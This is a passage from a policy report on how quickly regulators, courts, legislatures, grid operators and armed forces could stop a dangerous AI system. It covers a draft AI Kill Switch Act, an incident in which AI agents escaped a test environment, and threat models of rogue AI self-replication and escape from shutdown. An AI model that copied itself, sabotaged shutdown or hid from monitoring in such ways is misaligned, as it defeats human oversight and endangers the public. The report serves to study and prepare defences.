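An order also works better when the company it names has something to lose. Airlines need the FAA's permission to fly, and OpenAI wanted Italian customers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after receiving a legal order that threatened penalties. DeepSeek had less reason to comply with an authority whose power it denied.

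If the target refuses or can't be found, an intermediary can carry out the order instead, as hosting companies did in the TrickBot case and network operators did in Brazil. An intermediary usually has less reason to resist because the order isn't aimed at its own business, though Starlink was an exception. But an intermediary can affect only what passes through its own machines.

In the five regulatory cases, orders usually took effect within a day. The time before the order ranged from hours to months, depending on when officials learned of the danger and how much proof they wanted. A faster way to issue orders would have made little difference in California, where the department didn't know about the dragging.

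These cases, like published incidents in general, probably make responses look faster than they are, because they leave out dangers that regulators spent years considering or did nothing about.

### Software with no owner who obeys

A court can't punish a program for ignoring an order, so it has to direct the order at a company or person it can punish. If an AI agent were running outside its developer's control, an order to the developer wouldn't stop it on machines the developer couldn't reach. The court would have to direct its order at whoever controlled those machines, and someone would have to find those people first.

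TrickBot's human operators added 59 servers in 12 days. If the number of copies of an AI system doubled every 24 hours and 13 minutes, as in the earlier example where finding new chips takes a day, one copy would become about 3,800 in the same period. That growth rate is only an illustration. The need for specialised chips would help the authorities, because relatively few companies rent them out in large numbers.

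Courts can avoid requiring a new case for each new machine. In a case against a Russian hacking group, a US court let Microsoft ask a court-appointed monitor to approve the seizure of newly discovered web addresses. A similar order could cover new copies of an AI system, but investigators would still have to find each copy.

Borders add delays. A judge in Virginia can give orders to a hosting company in the US, but Microsoft needed partners in other countries to deal with servers there. If a foreign company refused to help, officials might have to ask its government or courts, and the request could take months.

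Courts sometimes let officials act directly on infected machines. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft revealed that hackers were exploiting flaws in its email server software, Exchange. Many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of machines still contained programs that gave the hackers access. On 9 April, 38 days after the disclosure, a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to copy and delete those programs without asking the owners first. The Justice Department announced the operation four days later. The FBI didn't fix the underlying flaws, so hackers could have broken in again.

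The FBI knew where the programs were and could delete them with a simple command. A capable AI agent might move to other machines while officials were still preparing their court application.

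## How quickly legislatures act

If no regulator or court has a suitable power, a legislature has to create one. This happens in three stages: from the first visible sign of a problem to a bill, from the bill to its enactment, and from enactment to the date the law takes effect, when people must obey it or officials can use it. News reports usually give the length of only the second stage, which can be the shortest in an emergency.

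### Ordinary laws

The EU publishes the clearest statistics. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers 415 laws completed between July 2019 and mid-2024. They took an average of 20 months from the European Commission's proposal to signature. Laws handled under Parliament's urgent procedure averaged 1.7 months, and the others averaged 24. Laws took longest, an average of 39 months, when Parliament and the Council of national ministers failed to agree at first reading. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives the same figure for the previous five-year term.

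Parliament used the urgent procedure mostly for narrow, often temporary measures that nearly everyone supported, dealing with Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, so the procedure wouldn't make every EU law 14 times as fast. One of the more substantial examples, a law to speed up ammunition production, took 78 days from proposal to signature in 2023.

In the US, most proposals never become law. The European Parliamentary Research Service counts 16,601 bills and resolutions in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, and 2% succeeded. Successful bills commonly take between a few months and most of a Congress's two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a bill's path as rarely predictable.

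A bill dies if it hasn't passed by the end of a Congress, and its supporters have to introduce it again. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) found that many bills that died on the Senate floor passed in a later Congress. Timing only the successful attempt understates how long these bills took to become law.

A UK government bill usually takes several months to a year to go from introduction to royal assent, the formal step that makes it law. Most of these bills pass, because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable.

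### The fastest emergency laws

| Law | First sign | Bill | Enactment | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy (15 September 2008) | The Treasury sends Congress a draft (20 September) | 3 October | Higher deposit insurance the same day, first purchases of bank shares on 28 October |
| UK Coronavirus Act | The UK reports its first cases (31 January 2020) | 19 March | 25 March | Many provisions the same day |
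| US CARES Act | The US reports its first case (21 January 2020) | 19 March | 27 March | Small businesses can apply for loans from 3 April |
| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | British Steel announces plans that could close its blast furnaces (27 March 2025) | 12 April | 12 April | The same day |

The four bills each became law within 13 days, the fastest in less than a day. In both pandemic cases, the time before the bill was much longer, at 48 days in the UK and 58 in the US. The starting dates are debatable, especially for the 2008 law, since banks had been in trouble for more than a year when Lehman Brothers failed.

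The 2008 law is also the best-known example of an emergency bill that failed at first. In a three-page draft, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from banks. Leaders of both parties supported an expanded version, but the House of Representatives rejected it by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September. Share prices fell sharply that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House approved it by 263 to 171 on 3 October, four days after the failed vote, and President George W. Bush signed it within hours.

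The official introduction dates of both American emergency laws overstate how long they took to pass. The Senate inserted each law's text into an unrelated bill that the House had already passed, both to save time and to satisfy a constitutional rule that tax bills must start in the House. Those bills were introduced in March 2007 and January 2019, about 19 and 14 months before the emergency laws were enacted.

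### What made the speed possible

Officials had done some of the work in advance. UK civil servants had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after an exercise in 2016, and they adapted it for the coronavirus. In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed, US Treasury staff had written a bank rescue plan called "Break the Glass". The plan saved time later, but it didn't settle how to rescue the banks. The Treasury asked Congress for money to buy troubled assets, then used much of it to buy bank shares instead.

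The harm was also easy to see. After the first House vote in 2008, members could watch the stock market react. In March 2020, hospitals were filling up and businesses were closing. An AI system that was quietly copying itself might give legislators no such evidence until much later.

Agreement between party leaders mattered most in the US, where a minority of senators can hold up a bill. The CARES Act stalled in two procedural votes on 22 and 23 March, but passed the Senate by 96 to 0 after the leaders reached a deal. In the UK, the opposition supported the Coronavirus Act, and the Commons completed all the bill's stages in one day.

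The content of the laws also helped them pass quickly. The American laws mostly gave out money, which few recipients oppose. The steel law is closer to what an AI emergency might require, because it let a minister direct how a private company used its plant. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed it that day, after ministers concluded that the company was about to let its furnaces go cold. However, that law was meant to keep a plant running, and legislators would probably argue longer about shutting down a product that millions of people use.

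### Laws on AI

AI laws have taken as long to pass as other laws, or longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU signed it on 13 June 2024, almost 38 months later. That is nearly twice the average for an EU law.

The technology changed while the law was being negotiated. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council later added them, and they became one of the main points of dispute after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A faster process would have produced a law without rules for the systems that now cause the most concern.

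Most AI laws also give companies and regulators a long time to prepare:

| Provision | Enacted | Applies from | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on the safety of leading AI models | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, on the same subject | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months |
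| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 26 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | Almost 42 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | June 2024 | 2 August 2028 | Almost 50 months |

The last two waits were originally shorter. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both, partly because the technical standards that companies would need weren't ready. The change took effect in late July 2026, days before the first deadline. The EU therefore needed only about eight months to change dates already written into law.

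In New York, legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes and didn't sign it until December. The law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

California's law, which looks like the fastest in the table, was the state's second attempt. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took almost 23 months to put a law into effect.

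### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill now before the US Congress would create an emergency power for the situation this report covers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and two days after OpenAI said its models were responsible. As in the pandemic, a text was already available when the crisis made it topical. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the incident.

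The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down.

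The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so the department might first tell a company to slow a system down or suspend some accounts. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and the government would have no switch of its own.

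| Step in the draft | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days from becoming aware of it |
| The department consults other officials and issues an order | No limit |
| The company complies and confirms that it has done so | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks the department to reconsider | 48 hours from the order |
| The department answers | 5 days from the request, after which silence means refusal |
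| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days from the order |

The order would stay in force while the department reconsidered it, so a company couldn't delay compliance by objecting. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The 15-day reporting deadline is the weak point. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on 19 July. If the 15 days had started then, the report would have been due on 3 August, five days after OpenAI shut down the last of the models involved. The department could act sooner if it learned of an incident some other way, but when Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

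The bill might not have applied to that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The department could argue that agents are no longer being tested once they leave the test environment, since the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could dispute the order in court.

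### Why the bill hasn't moved

On 26 November, 126 days after its introduction, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

One senator's objection was enough to stop a related Senate bill from passing quickly. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced AI models but leave companies in charge of using it. On 16 September, Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that can take minutes if nobody objects. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that such a broad requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed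 a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because a study would cause more delay.

The elections slowed Congress further. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that same day, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November vote. The Democrats then won both chambers, with majorities from January of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

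These majorities may not be enough. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. President Trump also said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Giella adds that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperate.

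Members of Congress who want an AI law also disagree about whether it should override state laws. Lieu would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill to oversee leading AI developers, would have barred states from adding certain duties of their own. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author is rewriting that provision and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

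### Laws as preparation

Supporters of such laws can reply that a legislature doesn't need to act during an incident, because its job is to create powers beforehand that officials can use within hours. For example, the legal basis in England for the UK's first lockdown, in March 2020, was a public health law from 1984, and the quickly passed Coronavirus Act wasn't needed. The prime minister announced the restrictions on 23 March, and they became legally binding on 26 March. The groundings and emergency orders by regulators also relied on existing powers.

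Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," citing the suspension of Claude Fable 5. He objects that export controls had no defined risk thresholds for AI and no steps between doing nothing and a shutdown. Opponents can answer that the improvised order still worked within hours, though it might not have worked on a company with less to lose.

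Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a dedicated power would be much quicker. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The draft partly supports him, because an order must wait until officials have learned of an incident, consulted each other and concluded that it has already occurred. A law removes the wait for a legal basis, but detecting and attributing an incident still takes as long as before.

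The reply is still largely right, and it means a legislature's speed should be compared with the time until the first incident that needs the law. A law that takes three years can be in time if that incident comes in the fourth year, even if the incident leaves only an hour to act. Nobody knows when it will come, so every month of delay adds to the risk that it comes before the law. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law on 2 January 2027, the day before this Congress ends, the department would have until 2 April to write the rules on shutdown capability.

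## How quickly electricity and networks can be switched off

If a company can't or won't shut down an AI system, officials could try to cut off its electricity or network connections. A circuit breaker can disconnect a power line in less than a tenth of a second, but somebody has to decide to use it, and a data center that loses grid power can run on its own batteries and generators for a day or two.

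### From the breaker to the last of the fuel

Protective relays continuously measure current and voltage on power lines. When a relay detects a fault, such as a short circuit, it signals a circuit breaker to open. In July 2024, equipment in Virginia cleared six successive faults in 42 to 66 milliseconds each, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

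A deliberate disconnection takes longer because a person has to order it. When a grid runs short of power, its operator tells utilities to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid working. Texas's operators did this in the early hours of 15 February 2021, after a winter storm had disabled many power plants. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds before the cuts raised it again. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, many more plants could have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have failed.

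Those operators could see the danger on their instruments, had trained for it and didn't need permission to act. If officials asked them to disconnect a data center because of what its software was doing, the operators would see nothing wrong on their instruments and would probably want legal advice first.

A data center's computers keep running after the breaker opens. NERC explains that batteries take over instantly and supply the data center until its generators have started. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. Himoinsa, a generator manufacturer, says a generator takes over after about 10 seconds. Data centers' diesel generators can typically run for 24 to 48 hours, depending on the fuel available, according to BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025).

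| Step | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relay and breaker isolate a faulty line | The fault begins | The breaker has cleared it | 42 to 66 ms (Virginia, 2024) |
| Operators shed load | The frequency falls below 59.4 Hz | It rises above 59.4 Hz again | 4 min 23 s (Texas, 2021) |
| Batteries take over | The grid voltage drops | The batteries supply the computers | Almost instant |
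| Generators take over | The grid supply fails | The generators supply the site | About 10 s |
| Generators run out of fuel | The generators start | The fuel is gone | Typically 24 to 48 h |

Even 24 hours of backup generator power is more than a million times as long as the breaker takes to open. Fuel deliveries would keep the generators running longer, so officials would also have to stop the tankers.

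Many data centers have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that disconnects the batteries as well as the grid supply. Someone at the site can therefore stop the computers within seconds, but a grid operator can't do so remotely.

### The data centers that left the grid by themselves

At about 19:00 Eastern time on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a power line in Virginia. The breakers opened, then automatically closed again several times in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so nearby customers experienced six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds.

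About 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid when the data centers' own equipment switched them to backup power. No utility had disconnected any of it. Equipment at some sites counts voltage drops and typically takes the site off the grid after three within a minute, and a person then has to reconnect it. About 1,260 megawatts left at the third drop, 16 seconds after the first, and didn't return for hours.

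The computers probably kept working throughout. Shalin Savalia, who designs electrical systems for data centers, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a site can switch to backup power without losing a transaction. A grid operator who sees demand fall by 1,500 megawatts therefore can't tell from the drop whether any computers have stopped.

A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern US, reports that data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to disconnect. In all, the grid lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, almost 4% of PJM's total at the time. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC's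 standards allow.

The grid withstood this, but such events show why an operator might refuse to disconnect every data center in a region at once. Power plants have to reduce their output as quickly as demand falls, or voltage and frequency rise and can damage equipment. An operator would probably disconnect the sites in stages and check the grid after each one.

Smaller events like these are common. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has counted 28 occasions since the start of 2023 when at least 100 megawatts of large electronic load disconnected itself. Regulators are now writing standards to make data centers stay connected through brief faults, which will protect the grid but won't make the computers easier to stop.

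### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in 27 seconds. The times below are in local Spanish time and come from a preliminary account (2025) and the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), both by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
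| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Generators supplying another 1,655 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The collapse is complete |
| 00:22 the next day | Operators finish restoring Portugal's transmission grid |
| About 04:00 the next day | Operators finish restoring Spain's transmission grid |

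The voltage had risen so high that generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised it further. Spain had shunt reactors, which could lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff didn't have time to connect the rest. An automatic trigger can be fast enough and still fail if it was designed for a different emergency. Load shedding started automatically in both countries, but it couldn't stop the collapse because it corrects a shortage of power, not excess voltage.

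Restoring the transmission grid took almost 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain, around 2,000 times as long as the collapse. Homes may have waited longer for power, since *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out*, from the German research centre emergenCITY, puts the whole outage at about 23 hours.

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that Spain's operators began restoring power with electricity from France and Morocco. Portugal's had to start two power plants without any outside supply. The first attempts failed, and the plants didn't start until 16:11 and 17:26. A country that deliberately shut down its grid might also have to restart it without outside supply, especially if its neighbours had shut down theirs too.

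Many data centers kept running. Equinix, a large operator, told reporters that its sites in both countries worked throughout the blackout. Yet Spanish internet traffic fell to 60% below the previous week's level, and then to about 80% below it within five hours, according to BeBeez. Converge Digest's *Madrid Internet Traffic Dropped 75% During Power Outage* reports that the exchange equipment where networks pass traffic to one another was unaffected. The blackout mostly disconnected people and left machines able to communicate, which is close to the opposite of what officials trying to stop an AI system would want.

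### What Texas can order

Texas has gone unusually far in preparing to disconnect data centers. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires utilities to be able to reduce a large customer's load when they shed load across the grid. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* section requires them to install any necessary equipment before they connect the customer. The rules apply to sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect from January 2026, according to Utility Dive, and only to non-critical customers, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*.

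ERCOT can also act slightly earlier in a grid emergency. Once it has used almost all its other reserves, it can have utilities order large customers to reduce their use or switch to backup generators, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas project. The utilities have to give notice. The bill the Texas Legislature passed doesn't let sites exceed emissions limits when they do this, which may restrict how long some can run on diesel. A separate voluntary programme pays customers to use less, but requires at least 24 hours' notice.

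In 2026 Texas's utility regulator set notice periods for one planned AI data center. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, should give the site 60 minutes' warning "when practicable", and that the data center's operator can volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. The companies behind the site had argued that forcing all of it offline was disproportionate.

These powers are for electricity shortages, so an official who feared an AI system couldn't use them when the grid had plenty of power. A data center ordered to switch to its generators could also comply without stopping any of its computers. Legislators could still write a law for AI emergencies that relied on the switches already in place.

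### Two national internet shutdowns

Governments have much more practice at cutting off the internet than at cutting off data centers. On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, Uganda's communications regulator ordered network operators to suspend public internet access from 18:00 that day. On 29 September 2025, an Afghan official told AFP that the government was about to cut the country's fibre-optic network, and traffic disappeared within minutes.

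| Country | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | What stayed connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | The regulator issues its order (13 January 2026) | Traffic collapses (about 18:00) | Less than 18 h | Exempted services, including hospital and banking systems |
| Afghanistan | An official warns of the cut (just before 17:00 on 29 September 2025) | Traffic falls almost to zero (soon after 17:00) | Minutes | Some satellite links |

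The Ugandan duration includes the hours that operators spent waiting for the deadline, so the technical work may have taken minutes. The Afghan duration is measured from a public warning, but the government must have given the order earlier. Its technicians also had recent practice, because the government had already cut fibre connections in several provinces that month. Afghanistan's shutdown lasted about two days.

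Both governments controlled the licences of a fairly small number of network operators, and neither had to persuade a court. They also wanted to stop people from communicating, and most people can't easily find another way to connect. In Uganda, an AI agent on an exempted hospital or banking server would still have had a connection. Ending all exemptions would cut that connection, but some of the harm would fall on patients.

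### RAND's three last-resort options

Shutting down one country's internet might achieve little if copies of an AI system were already running in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examined three ways the US might respond quickly and alone to an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival, and concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

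The first way to cut off electricity and networks is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics below. The pulse acts in a tiny fraction of a second, not counting the time armed forces need to carry out the order. But one explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland US would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Armed forces would also have to stagger the explosions, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses, and nobody knows how much.

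Nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do, either. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and many data centers have thick walls and few windows. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more energy, so the pulses might destroy the grid but leave many computers intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

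The second option is a global internet shutdown, which Vermeer divides into three methods. One targets the routes that networks announce to each other to direct traffic. In January 2011, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew their routes within about 20 minutes, though one provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for almost four more days. Doing this worldwide would require simultaneous control of nearly all the largest backbone providers, many of them outside the US. Automatic systems might also detect the change and reverse it.

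A second method targets the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. Vermeer considers this method more practical, but it is slow because other servers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need the lookups.

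The third method is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but that disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private cables would still carry some data.

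Even a partial shutdown could slow an AI system's spread. Cutting a connection from 10 gigabits per second to 100 megabits per second would increase the time needed to copy a terabyte of weights from 13 minutes to more than 22 hours. Short messages between existing copies would still get through easily. None of the three methods would delete those copies, and people would have to find them without the internet.

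Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI tools of two types. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. The other would find copies of the system and delete them. In principle, both could act as fast as their target, but nobody has shown that they would work, so their response time is unknown. They would need advanced hacking abilities, and the deleting type might have to be so independent that people lost control of it too. Limits that kept it safe might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. Its main advantage would be that governments could give it whole data centers, while the rogue system had to steal its computing power.

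Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. His pessimism depends partly on how capable he assumes the rogue system is. A weaker system might fail to find new routes after a network shutdown, or stop working without people to maintain its machines. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, because they aren't global. He told Vox that people propose such "wild options" as if they were viable.

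### One known site or many unknown ones

If an AI system runs at a single known site and the operator cooperates, staff can stop it within seconds of deciding to. If the operator refuses, officials should probably cut the network connections before the electricity, because a data center on backup power can keep sending data for a day or two, long enough to copy the system's weights elsewhere. Once the connections are cut, the system can still run, but it can do little outside the building. Officials would need to know about all the site's connections, including any by satellite, and large data centers usually have several.

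When many sites are unknown, finding them takes most of the time, and electricity use does little to reveal them. A server with eight H200 chips, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. The Texas law applies from 75 megawatts, enough to power about 7,500 such servers. A utility could hardly pick out a single server among its ordinary customers.

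Officials who couldn't find the copies of an AI system could cut power to whole regions instead. Judging by the Iberian blackout, homes would lose power immediately, but data centers could keep running until their backup generators ran out of fuel.

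## How quickly armed forces act

If nobody can or will switch off a data center that runs a dangerous AI system, officials may ask the armed forces to seize or destroy it. Armed forces keep some crews ready to move within minutes. Their published readiness times usually start from an alarm or an order, so they don't include the time needed to notice the threat, pass on the warning and decide to act. A weapon then has to reach the right target, and a large operation has to wait for enough troops to assemble.

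### Fighters on alert

NATO keeps armed fighter jets ready day and night to intercept unidentified aircraft. NATO (2021) puts the time from the launch alarm to take-off at less than 15 minutes. Smithsonian Magazine describes a 2017 training exercise in which Spanish fighters left eight minutes after the alarm.

Several steps come before the alarm, according to a NATO video published by the 106th Rescue Wing, a US Air National Guard unit. Radar detects an aircraft that isn't transmitting an identification code, and air traffic controllers try to contact it. If they can't, commanders may decide to launch fighters. The 15 minutes don't include these steps or the flight to the aircraft.

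### The air defence of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks, used radar data and recorded calls to reconstruct how the air defences responded to four hijacked airliners. Civilian controllers saw the first signs of trouble, but only the military had fighters. The table gives the Eastern time at which the regional air defence staff heard about each flight.

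| Flight | First sign | Air defence staff hear of it | Crash | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | The pilots stop responding (8:14) | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40 | 8 min 48 s |
| United 175 | Its identification code changes (8:47) | 9:03 | 9:03:11 | None |
| American 77 | It leaves its planned route (8:54) | 9:34, only as missing | 9:37:46 | Under 4 min |
| United 93 | Controllers hear sounds of a struggle (9:28) | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | None |

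The warnings took between 16 and 40 minutes to reach the air defence staff. The official procedure required controllers to report a hijacking to the headquarters of the FAA, the aviation regulator. Headquarters would then ask the Pentagon for help, and the Pentagon would seek approval from the defence secretary's office. Controllers in Boston skipped these steps and called the air defence staff directly about American 11, which gave the military its longest warning of the day. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93 and learned that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later nobody had decided, and FAA headquarters never made the request.

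The fighters took off quickly. The first pair was airborne at 8:53, seven minutes after the launch order and 15 minutes after the call from Boston. The second pair took off at 9:30, also about seven minutes after the order. But the hijackers of American 11 had switched off its identification signal, so the air defence staff couldn't tell the first pair where to go. The second pair launched because of a false report that American 11 was still flying towards Washington, then flew out over the ocean because of a misunderstood flight plan. It was about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

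Vice President Dick Cheney gave permission to shoot between 10:10 and 10:15, after all four aircraft had crashed. The order reached the air defence staff at 10:31, but they didn't pass it to the pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Leaders in Washington believed the pilots already had the order.

Two responses that didn't depend on the military worked better. At 9:42 the national operations manager for civilian air traffic, Ben Sliney, learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon and ordered all aircraft to land. About 4,500 did so without incident. The passengers of United 93, who had heard about the earlier attacks by phone, began to fight the hijackers at 9:57, and the plane crashed about six minutes later. The Commission estimates that it would otherwise have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, and doubts that fighter jets would have stopped it.

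Military officials at first described a much better chance of stopping the attacks. In May 2003 they testified that they were warned early enough to have had 14 minutes to respond to American 77 and 47 minutes to respond to United 93. The Commission found both claims wrong.

The US had seven alert sites on the day of the September 11 attacks. By 2009 it had 18, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2009). More sites shorten the flight to a target, but they don't make warnings arrive sooner.

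### The president's decision in a nuclear attack

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the US, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the president wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed, the military would have to detect and assess the attack, brief the president and launch its own missiles within that time. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

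If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and every step except the president's decision takes 20 minutes in total, the president has ten minutes to decide. A missile that arrives in 15 minutes hits before those steps are complete, so the president could decide before impact only if they took less time.

The president has these few minutes to decide because others have prepared in advance. The law lets the president alone order a nuclear strike, without anyone else's agreement. A military aide stays nearby with a case that reportedly contains ready-made war plans, and the president carries a card with identification codes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the decision. Without these preparations, officials would have to work while the missiles were in flight to draw up a plan,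 decide who could approve it and find a secure way to send the order.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) studied for Congress how to relieve this time pressure. They recommend keeping the ability to launch quickly while also preparing senior advisers better, improving early warning, and making nuclear forces and communications harder to destroy. The last measure gives the president more time to decide, because if enough weapons and communications would survive an attack, the president could wait without losing the ability to respond.

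The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes a proposal for the president to decide during an attack but order the military to wait until later to act. The delay would give officials a chance to discover that a warning was false.

Decades of preparation for one kind of attack wouldn't help much with an unfamiliar one. In RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents, for instance, the participants didn't know how to take the systems at risk offline safely.

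### Finding a target

The flight of a weapon is often the shortest part of a strike. A Tomahawk cruise missile travels at about 880 kilometres an hour, so it covers 1,000 kilometres in a little over an hour. US air forces usually plan strikes over a cycle of about three days, though they can keep aircraft in the air for targets that appear suddenly.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows that finding a target can take much longer than attacking it. US intelligence identified a suspicious compound in Pakistan in August 2010. President Barack Obama approved a raid about eight months later, on 29 April 2011, although he couldn't be certain that bin Laden was inside. US forces arrived about two days after that and spent around 40 minutes at the compound.

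Armed forces that act faster on weak information can hit the wrong people. On 7 April 2003, a US bomber attacked a building in Baghdad where officials believed Saddam Hussein was meeting his aides. The crew dropped its bombs about 12 minutes after receiving the coordinates. The strike killed civilians, but Saddam survived.

### Calling up troops

Stated readiness times describe what a force is supposed to achieve, while call-ups in real emergencies show what happened. The table includes both.

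| Force | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Immediate Response Force, stated aim | The unit receives notice | The first troops depart | 18 h |
| NATO's most ready forces, stated aim | NATO calls on them | Well over 100,000 troops are ready | Up to 10 days |
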